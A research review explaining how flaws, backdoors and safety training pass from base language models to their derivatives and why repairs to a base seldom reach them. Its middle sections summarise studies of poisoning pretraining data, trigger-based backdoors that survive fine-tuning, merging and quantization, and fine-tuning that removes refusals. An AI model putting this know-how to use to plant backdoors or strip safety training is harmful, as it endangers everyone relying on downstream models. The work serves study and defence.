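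All eight worlds had the same songs and began with no downloads, so differences between them had to come from chance and imitation. The group without download counts gave an independent measure of each song's appeal. Seeing the counts made the most popular songs more popular and made success harder to predict, because different songs did well in different worlds. Both effects were stronger when the website listed songs in order of downloads. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could finish at almost any rank.

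Researchers can't divide AI developers into eight isolated groups, because developers learn about models from many places besides Hugging Face. But the site could randomise visibility, since it already calculates a trending score to rank models. It could move a randomly chosen half of new models up in search results for two weeks, then treat both halves alike and count each half's derivatives over the following months.

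The promoted models should attract more derivatives during the two weeks under almost any theory, so the useful comparison is between the groups afterwards. If early popularity attracts later developers, the promoted models should keep gaining derivatives faster than the others. If only quality and age matter, both groups should gain them at the same rate once the promotion ends, because randomisation makes their average quality the same.

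The experiment would need many models, since most never have a derivative. If 9% normally get at least one after the promotion period, detecting an increase to 10% with 80% probability would take about 13,500 models in each group. At 2,500 new models a day, Hugging Face could fill both groups in 11 days.

An easier test, which needs no intervention, is to compare base models with exact, unquantized copies that other people have uploaded. Both repositories contain the same weights, so quality can't explain why developers choose one over the other. Comparing how the original and the copy gain derivatives, across many models, would show how much depends on the uploader's reputation, on access rules and on which repository was ahead early on. This comparison wouldn't show why people prefer Qwen to Llama, because their weights differ.

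## How flaws and backdoors pass from a base model to its derivatives

Everyone who copies a base model's weights also copies its faults. Most developers then train their copy on new data or compress it. Whether a fault survives depends largely on whether changing it would serve the goal of that training or compression.

### Why training leaves most flaws alone

Like any training, fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce error, but only the error on the new examples. One step is

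$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}}),$$

where $L$ is the error on the new examples, $\nabla L$ lists how fast $L$ changes with each weight, and $\eta$ is a small step size. Suppose a model has a backdoor that makes it write insecure code when a certain phrase appears, and a law firm fine-tunes it on contracts. None of the contracts contains the phrase, so the backdoor adds nothing to $L$ and training has no reason to remove it.

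The backdoor may still fade, because it shares weights with other behaviour and training on contracts can change those weights. How much it fades depends on how far the weights move and whether the new task relies on the same ones.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that a vulnerability spreads from a parent model to its child but not the reverse, because the child starts from the parent's weights and creating it leaves the parent's files unchanged.

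### How a base model could acquire a backdoor

Keita Kurita, Paul Michel and Graham Neubig showed in 2020 that an attacker could poison a pretrained language model's weights so that a backdoor survived other people's fine-tuning. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write vulnerable code under certain conditions and then put them through safety training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that the backdoor stayed active even under reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers.

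In both studies the researchers had full control of the model. An outsider has less control, but language models learn from huge numbers of web pages, and anyone can publish one. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents an attacker would need. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger.

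At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, but 100 were not. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to attack.

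However, gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour and whether it survived post-training. They trained three models of Alibaba's Qwen3 design from scratch on 100 billion tokens (word fragments), 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then post-trained the models on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent run a command chosen by the attacker.

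In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the more effective type of trigger produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 10.5% for the other type. The higher figure was 92.0% after the first of three post-training stages, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third, so the later stages hardly affected the backdoor. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks and almost never ran the command without the trigger.

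The 92.7% could result from a success rate of about 8% per try if every prompt were equally vulnerable, and the average rate can't be lower than that. Even 8% is enough for an attacker whose target uses the agent all day.

The two studies also used very different amounts of poisoned data. A share of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, while the 250 documents in the earlier study contained about 420,000. But Hu and colleagues also tried 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, and the largest model still ran the command in some tests. A few hundred documents might therefore be enough to get a dangerous, though less reliable, backdoor into a finished model. Success rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion for the more effective trigger.

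### Quantized copies

Quantization rounds a model's weights, usually without further training, so a quantized copy should keep most of its parent's behaviour, good or bad. Rounding can still change how strongly a trait appears.

*Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a hidden preference for pandas and then quantized the model in several ways. One quantized copy showed the preference four times as strongly as another with nearly identical weights. The preference could be stronger or weaker after quantization than in the 16-bit original, so testing the original would not have shown how either copy behaved.

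An attacker can also design a flaw that stays dormant until the model is quantized, so the full-precision parent looks clean. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in small models, this attack often failed when the user picked a different quantization format from the one the attacker had prepared for.

### Adapters and full fine-tunes

An adapter leaves all of its parent's weights in place, including those responsible for a backdoor. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, measured how much this matters. They took poisoned versions of three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA), with two types of trigger, and trained each on three clean datasets, once with an adapter and once by full fine-tuning. Before this training, every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time. Averaged over the models and triggers, the success rates afterwards were:

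| New task | With an adapter | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 98% | 36% |
| Judging product reviews | 96% | 55% |
| Judging grammar | 100% | 100% |

The adapters removed almost nothing. Full fine-tuning helped in some cases, with individual results as low as 9%, but it did not help the models fine-tuned to judge grammar.

A likely reason is that the researchers had planted all the backdoors with film reviews, so further training on reviews changed weights that the backdoor also used, while training on grammar apparently did not. The grammar result may be partly spurious. Inserting a stray word or sentence makes a text less grammatical, and the attacker probably wanted the answer "ungrammatical", so some of the recorded successes may be correct answers.

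Luong and Chen argue that adapters fail because their changes are too weak. They analyse a simplified model with one layer, in which the output comes from $W + s\,\Delta W$, where $W$ is the poisoned matrix, $\Delta W$ is the adapter's contribution and $s$ scales it. On a triggered input, $W$ favours the attacker's answer and $\Delta W$ favours the correct one. Under their assumptions the correct answer is certain to win if

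$$s > \frac{\sigma_W}{\rho\,\sigma_{\Delta}},$$

where $\sigma_W$ and $\sigma_\Delta$ are the largest factors by which each matrix can stretch an input, and $\rho$ measures how consistently the adapter favours the correct answer with and without the trigger. In the adapters they examined, $\sigma_\Delta$ was far smaller than $\sigma_W$, so $s$ would have to be very large. Scaling up a finished adapter did eventually suppress the backdoor, but at the highest setting the model also became worse at its task.

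Their published threshold is lower than the one here because it includes a factor for the backdoor's strength. But they assume only a minimum for that strength, so a stronger backdoor could survive above their threshold. The threshold here holds in every case.

Repeated fine-tuning usually removes more of a backdoor than a single round does. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found that ordinary backdoors in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models lost 50 to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of clean training. A backdoor they designed to last kept more than 99% of its effectiveness. So an accidental or clumsy flaw may well disappear over a long series of derivatives, but a careful attacker can probably prevent that.

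People who fine-tune a backdoored base model would have trouble noticing the backdoor. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after researchers fine-tuned the model to sort news articles. The fine-tuned model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one made from a clean base.

### Merges

Merging can dilute a flaw, but only if the other parents don't have it. Suppose $n$ models all descend from a base with weights $\theta_0$, and model $i$ has weights $\theta_0 + d_i$. Their average is

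$$\theta_0 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i.$$

If someone planted a backdoor in just one of these models, averaging shrinks the change responsible for it to $1/n$ of its original size, but averaging leaves a backdoor that was already in $\theta_0$ at full strength. Since the parents of a merge usually share an ancestor, merging offers little protection against flaws in a popular base model.

Experiments fit the first half of this argument well. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) proposed removing backdoors from a suspect model by averaging it with several others, some of which could have backdoors of their own as long as these were different. In *Merge Hijacking* (2025), an ordinary backdoor in Llama-3-8B worked 100% of the time before merging and never afterwards. But a backdoor designed to survive merging still worked more than 90% of the time, across three models and four merging methods.

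The evidence on flaws in the common ancestor comes from natural weaknesses. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tested ten pairwise merges made from five specialised versions of Llama 2. The merges refused almost all plain harmful requests, but adversarial text that exploited weaknesses of the shared pretrained model worked on them, and worked better than other attacks.

### Distillation

A distilled student can inherit a flaw only through its teacher's outputs. This makes backdoors hard to pass on, because the teacher does not show the backdoored behaviour unless a prompt contains the trigger. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports that existing backdoors do not reliably pass to students, but that an attacker who can guess what kind of text the prompts will contain can build one that does.

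Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, tested what happens when some triggers do get into the prompts. They gave teachers from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families a backdoor that made them refuse harmless requests, then distilled each into a smaller student model of the same family with 3,000 prompts. When 5% of the prompts contained the trigger, the students refused between 16% and 97% of test prompts containing it, depending on the family and the trigger's position in the prompt. When none did, the students refused no more often on the trigger than on other meaningless strings.

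Even this transfer comes partly from the training examples rather than the teacher. The researchers also trained students on the same prompts without a teacher, using human-written answers for the clean prompts and the planted refusal for the 150 triggered ones. When the trigger was always in the same place, Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well this way, refusing on 87 to 93% of triggered tests. Anyone who can add 150 such examples to the training data therefore doesn't need a poisoned teacher to plant the backdoor.

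The Qwen student, the smallest of the three, did need a teacher. It refused in about 10% of tests without one and 62% after training on the teacher's text. Adding the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each possible next word raised this to 95%. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) also found that refusal backdoors pass only weakly through text and much better through probabilities. Many people distil from a closed model whose developer provides text but not full probabilities, which should make their models less likely to inherit such a backdoor.

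A student's backdoor can also be narrower than its teacher's. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger only at the end of a prompt usually responded to it elsewhere too, but their students rarely did. A test that placed the trigger anywhere but the end could easily miss a student's backdoor.

### Traits in unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found a stranger route, which they called subliminal learning. They had a teacher model with a trait, such as a preference for cats, generate sequences of numbers. They then removed everything except the numbers and trained a student model on them. The student sometimes acquired the preference. The trait transferred when the two models came from the same base model or closely matched ones.

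A short calculation suggests why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount $d$, and let $J$ be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $Jd$. If training minimises the squared difference, one step changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{T}Jd$, and the overlap between this change and $d$ is

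$$d\cdot\left(\eta J^{T}Jd\right) = \eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore moves towards the teacher's weights or not at all, whatever the prompts are about. If it moves, it may also pick up the teacher's other traits. The argument fails if the two models have unrelated weights, because $d$ is then not small.

The calculation gives only the direction of the change, and in practice the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 sequences from a teacher that they had instructed to love wolves. With a well-chosen adapter size, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. When they removed the standing instructions that had accompanied the training examples, the share was only about 13%. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, and they did not find it in Llama 3.1. The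 calculation also doesn't cover their setup, in which the teacher had the student's starting weights and got its trait from the instruction alone.

Other information also passes through unrelated data. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, teachers trained on the questions of GPQA, a difficult science test, and then produced number sequences. Students trained only on those sequences scored higher on the test. A model's high score may therefore partly reflect its teacher's training on the test questions, even if the model itself was never trained on them.

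### A model with two ancestors

The distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 descend from one model through their weights and from another through their training data. DeepSeek made them by training existing Qwen and Llama models on answers generated by R1, its large reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B thus has weights from Alibaba's Qwen and training data from DeepSeek's R1, but the lineage graph can record only the link to Qwen.

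A backdoor in the original Qwen weights could survive in this model, as in any other fine-tune. A backdoor in R1 could reach it only if R1's answers showed the behaviour. Subliminal learning is unlikely because R1's base model is neither Qwen nor Llama. But R1's visible habits, including its errors and refusals, could pass directly to this model.

Developers then build on the student. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) includes it among four small base models chosen for how many derivatives they have. The four had about 2,700 tagged derivatives in total, and those made from the DeepSeek student also descend partly from R1.

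### Errors and weaknesses in common

Models in the same family can share flaws that nobody planted. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for pairs from the same company and a further 7.6 points higher for pairs with the same architecture. In a second dataset of 71 models, the same-company difference was only 2.2 points.

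*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found much less benefit in mixing model families. Doing so changed the rate of shared error by less than one percentage point, and the paper's two measures showed changes in opposite directions. However, two of the five families contained only one model each. Those two models were less accurate than average and appeared only in cross-family pairs, which made such pairs look worse.

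Neither study separates inheritance from other causes of shared errors. Models from one company may make the same mistakes because the company trained them on the same data, and models from different companies learn from much the same web text. The clearest case of descent is a pair of Meta models, one of which extends the other's language model to handle images. When both models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

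Adversarial prompts give better evidence, because they depend on details of a model's weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* cites 2025 experiments by Tan and colleagues, in which prompts optimised to defeat a pretrained model worked better on its fine-tuned derivatives than prompts optimised on unrelated models did. An attacker can therefore use a public base model to prepare attacks on private derivatives.

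### Losing safety training

By contrast, safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, seems to be easily weakened by fine-tuning. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples could undo it. They also found that fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary collections of instructions and answers, weakened it unintentionally, as *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) recounts. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports similar losses in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B after training on school mathematics, film reviews or computer code.

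Fine-tuning can still weaken safety training in recent models. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), 100 harmless training examples were enough to make a model comply with many harmful requests. Even when the researchers picked the examples that conflicted least with the earlier safety training, harmful requests succeeded more than 52% of the time. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) studied deliberate attempts to remove safety training and found that training an adapter on one harmful example per category made every model tested except Google's Gemma 2 significantly less safe. Gemma 2 also resisted ordinary fine-tuning on harmful answers, but not methods that train a model to prefer harmful answers to safe ones.

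*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several explanations for why safety training is easily undone. Safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, so a model that starts to comply with a harmful request tends to continue. It also relies on a small share of the weights and uses far less data than pretraining, so a model can easily slip back to its pretrained behavior.

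Quantization has less consistent effects. In *Q-resafe* (2025), compressing Llama-2-7B-Chat to 4 bits with the AWQ method raised the success rate of harmful requests from 29.8% to 42.4%. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) describes a 2026 study by Kadadekar in which the effect depended heavily on the format. Some formats, including AWQ, changed refusal rates by up to 57 percentage points, while one common 4-bit format never changed them by more than three.

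Differences between models can be larger than either effect. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) tested five models with harmful medical requests and found refusal rates from 10.2% to 74.9% before quantization, a wider gap than any that quantization caused. Two of the models that refused least often had medical training but no general training in following instructions.

Merging can dilute safety training too. The Llama 2 merges kept their refusals, but all their parent models had safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that when tuned versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 were merged with their untuned bases, scores on a test of toxic language fell to about the level of the base.

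A developer's safety evaluation therefore applies only to the model the developer tested. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) warns that a model can pass its evaluation and still have derivatives that would fail, and that no mechanism ensures anyone tests those derivatives before use.

### Do bad traits survive better than good ones?

After fine-tuning, derivatives usually seem to keep a base model's rare-trigger backdoors and lose its refusals, but this pattern does not hold for harmful and beneficial traits in general.

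Many harmful traits weaken or disappear in derivatives. Ordinary backdoors lost more than half of their effect over repeated fine-tuning, vanished in some merges, and did not pass through distillation when the prompts lacked the trigger. By contrast, most of a model's knowledge and language ability survives fine-tuning, which is why people build derivatives.

The experiments also favour backdoors over safety training. Researchers normally start with a backdoor that works almost perfectly, and several of the most durable ones came from teams that were trying to make them durable. Companies usually design safety training to work in the model they release, without trying to make it survive further training by others.

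A better explanation is how often the fine-tuning data involve the behaviour. Most datasets consist of questions followed by helpful answers, which train the model to comply and can lead it to comply with requests it should refuse. They almost never contain a backdoor's trigger. The planted behaviours needn't be harmful. Sumit and colleagues planted a polite refusal, and Cloud and colleagues planted a preference for cats.

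One could test this explanation by training four behaviours into a single model, two harmful and two harmless, with one of each pair needing a rare trigger. If the explanation is right, the two triggered behaviours should survive fine-tuning on ordinary data better than the two untriggered ones. If the two harmful behaviours survived better instead, survival would depend on harmfulness rather than on the trigger.

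### Laboratory backdoors and published models

In all the backdoor experiments described here, researchers planted the backdoors themselves, mostly in models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. The experiments show what an attacker could do, but not that any widely used base model has a backdoor. A lack of reported cases would be only weak evidence that these models have none, since the poisoned models that Hu and colleagues built behaved normally on ordinary tests.

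Loss of safety is easier to document, because some developers remove it on purpose and say so in the model card. *Safety Direction Adapter* includes published derivatives whose makers had removed refusals or trained on harmful data. Its sample favours well-documented models, so it can't show how common either practice is.

The closest real case to an inherited vulnerability concerns a model's files, not its behaviour. Files in an older format for storing weights can run hidden code on the computer that opens them, while the newer safetensors format stores only data. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traces one public model with a known vulnerability of this type to 82 demonstration apps and 24 fine-tuned derivatives on Hugging Face. Only four of the 24 derivatives had switched to the safer format. The paper does not report an actual attack, and a derivative saved afresh in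 the old format does not necessarily contain anything malicious.

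## Why a repaired base model does not repair its derivatives, and what could

Suppose IBM finds a backdoor in *granite-3.1-8b-base*, trains it away, and uploads the repaired weights to the same Hugging Face repository. Anyone who downloads the model after that gets the repaired version. But the fine-tunes and quantized copies people have already made from the original weights have their own weight files in their own repositories, so IBM's upload doesn't change them.

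For the repair to reach one of these models, its maintainer has to learn about the new weights, rebuild or patch the model, test the result and publish it. Users then have to download the new version. If a model descends from one of the fine-tunes, its maintainer may also have to wait for somebody to repair that fine-tune.

### What happens to each kind of derivative

Adapters can receive a repair without any action by their developers, because they run on the base model's own weights and loading software normally fetches the newest files from the base model's repository. After IBM's upload, the software would compute $W_{\text{repaired}} + BA$ instead of $W + BA$.

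Ordinary choices often keep a repair from reaching an adapter. If the user or the configuration file specifies a fixed revision (the repository's state at one moment), the software keeps loading the old weights. IBM might also publish the repaired model in a new repository, since Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* recommends separate repositories for different weights. Existing adapters would still point to the old one. If a developer trained an adapter on Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model, Alibaba's repair reaches the adapter only after Unsloth updates that copy.

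| Derivative | After the developer replaces the base weights | What a full repair takes |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter that loads the latest base | runs on the new weights, possibly worse | test it, and retrain it if necessary |
| Adapter with a fixed revision | keeps running on the old weights | change the revision, then test |
| Full fine-tune | no change | train again from the repaired base |
| Quantized copy | no change | quantize the repaired model |
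| Merge | no change | repair the parents, then merge again |
| Distilled student | no change | replace the faulty training examples and train again |

### Faults in the files around the weights

Some faults are in the small files that accompany the weights, such as the chat template. This short script converts a conversation into the single text that the model reads, with markers where each turn begins and ends. A mistake in the template can make a good model lose part of the conversation. Correcting it requires editing a few lines but no training, and the same edit should work for any derivative that uses the same conversation format.

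Outsiders can make such corrections too. Willison's *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth* describes how Daniel and Michael Han of Unsloth found bugs in the chat template of Microsoft's Phi-4 and in its tokenizer definition, which controls how the software splits text into tokens. They published corrected quantized copies.

### How far a correction to Gemma 4 spread

In July 2026, Google updated the whole Gemma 4 family, which it had already released, without changing its name, according to The Decoder's *Gemma 4 gets a stealth update that fixes tool calling bugs*. The update addressed shortened answers and errors in tool calling, the feature that lets a model run other programs. The 31-billion-parameter version's score on a telecom customer service test rose by 10.1 percentage points to 62.7%. Scores on four other tests rose by 0.4 to 4.5 points.

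Much of this improvement probably came from small text files. The security company Palo Alto Networks keeps a log of changes to the 31B repository. The log lists at least three corrections to the chat template after release, but no upload described as new weights.

Google corrected the template on 15 July, and the correction spread quickly to some copies. According to Palo Alto Networks, Unsloth had added it to its quantized copies of the small E4B model by 17 July, the 31B model by 18 July and the 12B model by 24 July. These appear to be the dates of Palo Alto Networks' scans, so the actual delays may have been shorter. Daniel Han made the changes by hand, and the log for the 31B copy shows that he had done the same for an earlier template update. Red Hat AI also edited the template by hand for its own quantized version of another Gemma 4 model, according to bdellabe's *Update chat_template.jinja*.

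Many other files needed the correction. *Gemma 4 31B GGUF Quality Benchmark*, by localbench, covered 53 quantized files of the 31B model from just four uploaders. The GGUF format stores the chat template in the same file as the weights, so a file keeps its old template until someone edits or replaces it. Users who already have the file, which is about 16 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, must download it again or tell their software to use a different template. According to a reply in the forum thread *Gemma 4 bug fixes and Research Request*, updating the program that runs the model may leave the old template in place.

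Even a correct file didn't guarantee a correct template. In *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a user of Ollama, a program for running models locally, found that Hugging Face's page for one Gemma 4 copy displayed the full template, but Hugging Face sent Ollama a much shorter one.

Google's own correction was also incomplete. A later proposal, *fix: chat_template, keep tool-call reasoning across later user turns*, noted that the model could still lose its earlier reasoning after the user sent another message.

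Nobody seems to have counted how many fine-tunes of Gemma 4 adopted the new template. The correction was easy to apply and made the model work better, so a safety patch that needs new weights or makes a model refuse more requests would probably spread more slowly.

### Noticing that the base has changed

Developers often change models without announcing a new version. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that weight files changed frequently and that many versions had no explicit number. Google replaced the weights of Gemma 4 12B in June 2026 without publishing an explanation, according to Techyon's *Google Updates Gemma 4 12B Model Weights on Hugging Face*, a short report based on a forum discussion. People who had already quantized the model couldn't tell whether they needed to do it again.

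Some developers don't even keep their own repositories up to date. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025), in *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models*, studied 325 model families whose developers write code on GitHub and publish models on Hugging Face. Changes on GitHub took an average of 15.82 days to show up on Hugging Face. In the most common pattern, found in 39.4% of cases, activity on the two sites barely overlapped, and often one went quiet while work continued on the other. The study compared only the timing of changes, so some of the later changes on Hugging Face may not have been the same fixes.

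Copying every change automatically would be risky, though. In November 2024, Alibaba replaced the weights of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct in the existing repository. In *Updated weights*, 0-hero (2024) of QuantFactory, a group that publishes quantized models, announced a version made from the new weights. Alibaba then withdrew them and called the upload an operator's mistake, according to *Change the 'Original model' link to tree/9092a8a, which contains the updated weights* (AaronFeng753). Automatic copying would have spread the mistaken weights to every derivative.

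### Why software packages have it easier

Programmers have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, a program lists the packages it depends on and the versions it accepts. An entry such as `^4.17.0` accepts any later version that begins with 4. If the package's author publishes a security fix as 4.17.1, the next fresh installation can fetch it without the program's author doing anything. Many projects also use a lock file, which keeps exact versions until someone updates it.

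Fixes still spread slowly. In 2018, Alexandre Decan and colleagues studied nearly 400 npm security reports and found that the number of vulnerable packages kept growing, according to *A Large-scale Fine-grained Analysis of Packages in Open-Source Software Ecosystems* (2024). *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann et al., 2019) found that a flaw in one package can affect thousands of others. It also found that up to 40% of all packages relied on code with a publicly known vulnerability, sometimes years after its disclosure.

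The lack of a compatible fix explains only part of the delay. *On the Impact of Security Vulnerabilities* (2021), which also covers the Ruby registry RubyGems, found that 40% of the vulnerabilities that packages were exposed to through their dependencies had already been fixed in a newer release with the same major version number.

The npm record is close to a best case for AI models. A JavaScript program keeps its dependencies in separate files, so replacing one leaves the program's own code untouched. A full fine-tune is more like a program whose author copied someone else's source code and edited every line slightly, without recording the changes. The base model's developer can't replace just the copied part, because every weight now reflects both the original training and the fine-tuning.

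Testing an update is also harder for models than for packages, because a good security fix in a package changes only one function, while new weights can alter any of a model's answers. The base_model tag has no equivalent of a version range, so a maintainer can't use it to accept minor repairs and reject major changes. Only adapters that load the latest base come close to npm's automatic updates, and nothing checks that the new base is compatible with them.

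### Rebasing

The most reliable way to repair a fine-tune is to rebase it, which means repeating the fine-tuning on the repaired base. The maintainer needs the original training data, the code and settings, and enough computing power. A year later, many maintainers no longer have any of these. For instance, a company may have deleted the customer data it trained on, or a developer may have rented the hardware for a weekend.

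In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) adapted Llama 3.0 8B Instruct to a single language by training it on about 15,000 examples for 30,000 steps, using four data-centre graphics chips. That much computing is cheap for a company but expensive for a volunteer who maintains dozens of models.

Quantized copies are much easier to rebase, because the maintainer can usually run the same conversion script again. Merges can also be recomputed with little compute once their parents have repaired versions. A distilled student with two ancestors, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, may need a separate repair for each.

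### Adding the repair as a weight difference

A maintainer who can't repeat the training can try adding the repair directly:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{derivative}} + (\theta_{\text{repaired}} - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

This needs no training data, only three sets of weights, so anyone who can download all three models can do it.

Imagine a model with three weights. The faulty base is (2, 1, 4), and its developer repairs it by changing the second weight, which gives (2, 0, 4). The difference is (0, −1, 0). A fine-tune of the faulty base has weights (2.5, 1, 3), so the patched fine-tune is

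$$(2.5,\,1,\,3) + (0,\,-1,\,0) = (2.5,\,0,\,3).$$

It now has the repaired second weight and keeps the fine-tuned values of the other two.

The sum works less well if fine-tuning also changed the second weight. If fine-tuning had raised it to 2, the patch would bring it back to 1, its value in the faulty base. If fine-tuning had already lowered it to 0, the patch would overshoot to −1.

In a real model, edits can interfere even when they change different weights, because the weights work together. Let $d$ be the change from fine-tuning and $r$ the change from the repair. For any output $f$ of the model, the combined effect is approximately

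$$(\text{effect of } d \text{ alone}) + (\text{effect of } r \text{ alone}) + d^{T}Hr,$$

where $H$ describes how the effect of changing one weight depends on the others. The last term is the interference. It doubles if either edit doubles in size and quadruples if both do, so the method should work best for small repairs to lightly fine-tuned models. For very large edits, even this approximation breaks down.

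Like merging, the subtraction requires identical architectures. If a developer has added words to the model's vocabulary or removed some layers, the lists of weights no longer line up. Separately trained models with the same architecture may not line up either, because equivalent parts can end up in a different order. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) describes a way to align such models before transferring the difference, without retraining or extra data. It leaves models with different numbers of layers to future work.

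The repair needs small adjustments for merges and quantized copies. If only one parent of a merge descends from the faulty base, and that parent contributed a share $\lambda$ of the weights, the maintainer should add $\lambda$ times the difference. For a quantized copy, it is better to patch the full-precision version and quantize it again. Rounding can still distort a small repair, so the quantized result needs its own test. With 16 evenly spaced levels between −1 and 1, increasing every weight by 0.01 would move only about one weight in 13 to the next level, and those weights would change by 0.13 rather than 0.01.

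### How well weight differences transfer

Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues popularised this kind of arithmetic in 2022. They subtracted a pretrained model's weights from those of a fine-tuned version and called the result a task vector. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic text and then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9.

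Lin and colleagues tested whether the weight changes from fine-tuning one version of a base model work on another version. This is in effect the repair formula, because adding a repair to a fine-tuned model gives the same sum as adding the fine-tuning changes to a repaired base. They fine-tuned Llama 3.0 8B Instruct for three languages and added each set of changes to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The Turkish model scored 43.2% on a general knowledge test both before and after the transfer, compared with 27.7% for Llama 3.1 alone. The Malagasy model improved from 30.8% to 32.3%. The Sinhala model scored 32.3% after the transfer, slightly below the 33.0% for Llama 3.1 alone.

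The results were much worse when the two versions were far apart. Lin and colleagues took five checkpoints from the training of OLMo 2 7B, an open model, and fine-tuned each on mathematics. Then they added the resulting differences to the other checkpoints. These are the results on school mathematics problems for the last one:

| What they added to the last checkpoint | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| nothing | 65.5% |
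| difference from 6,000 training steps earlier | 77.1% |
| difference from 12,000 steps earlier | 70.3% |
| difference from about 341,000 steps earlier | 17.3% |
| difference from about 641,000 steps earlier | 19.6% |
| no difference, direct fine-tuning instead | 75.5% |

Lin and colleagues found that the nearest difference did slightly better than fine-tuning directly, but the two oldest made the model far worse than leaving it unchanged. The gap in steps may not be the only cause, since the two oldest came from well inside an earlier stage of pretraining. The same risk applies to adapters, because an adapter is a compact weight difference. Loading one on a changed base adds that difference automatically, whether or not the changed base is still close enough to the original.

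A small repair should leave the base much closer to its old version than most of these checkpoints are to each other. But Lin and colleagues measured how well the fine-tuned abilities transferred, and no experiment here tests whether a backdoor stays removed after the same operation.

It also matters which two models the maintainer subtracts. When Lin and colleagues added Llama 3.0's instruction training to the pretrained Llama 3.1, the result scored 29.9% on a difficult mathematics test, compared with 28.8% for Llama 3.0 Instruct and 50.3% for Llama 3.1 Instruct. Most of Llama 3.1 Instruct's advantage evidently came from its own instruction training, which the combined model never received. So if a developer repairs only the Instruct version, subtracting one pretrained version from another would miss the repair.

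### Restoring refusals without a repaired base

Other methods try to restore the safety training that fine-tuning weakens. They don't need a repaired base, because the original base usually still refuses harmful requests.

*Safety Direction Adapter* averages an aligned base model's internal activity over a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, then subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a direction associated with danger and refusal. The method packages this direction as a very small adapter that pushes a model towards refusing. People can attach the same adapter to any fine-tune of that base and remove it later.

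The study tested this patch and two earlier methods, SafetyLock and RESTA, on publicly available models. SafetyLock adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs, and RESTA adds a weight difference that represents safety training. The table gives averages for models related to Llama 3.2 1B. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

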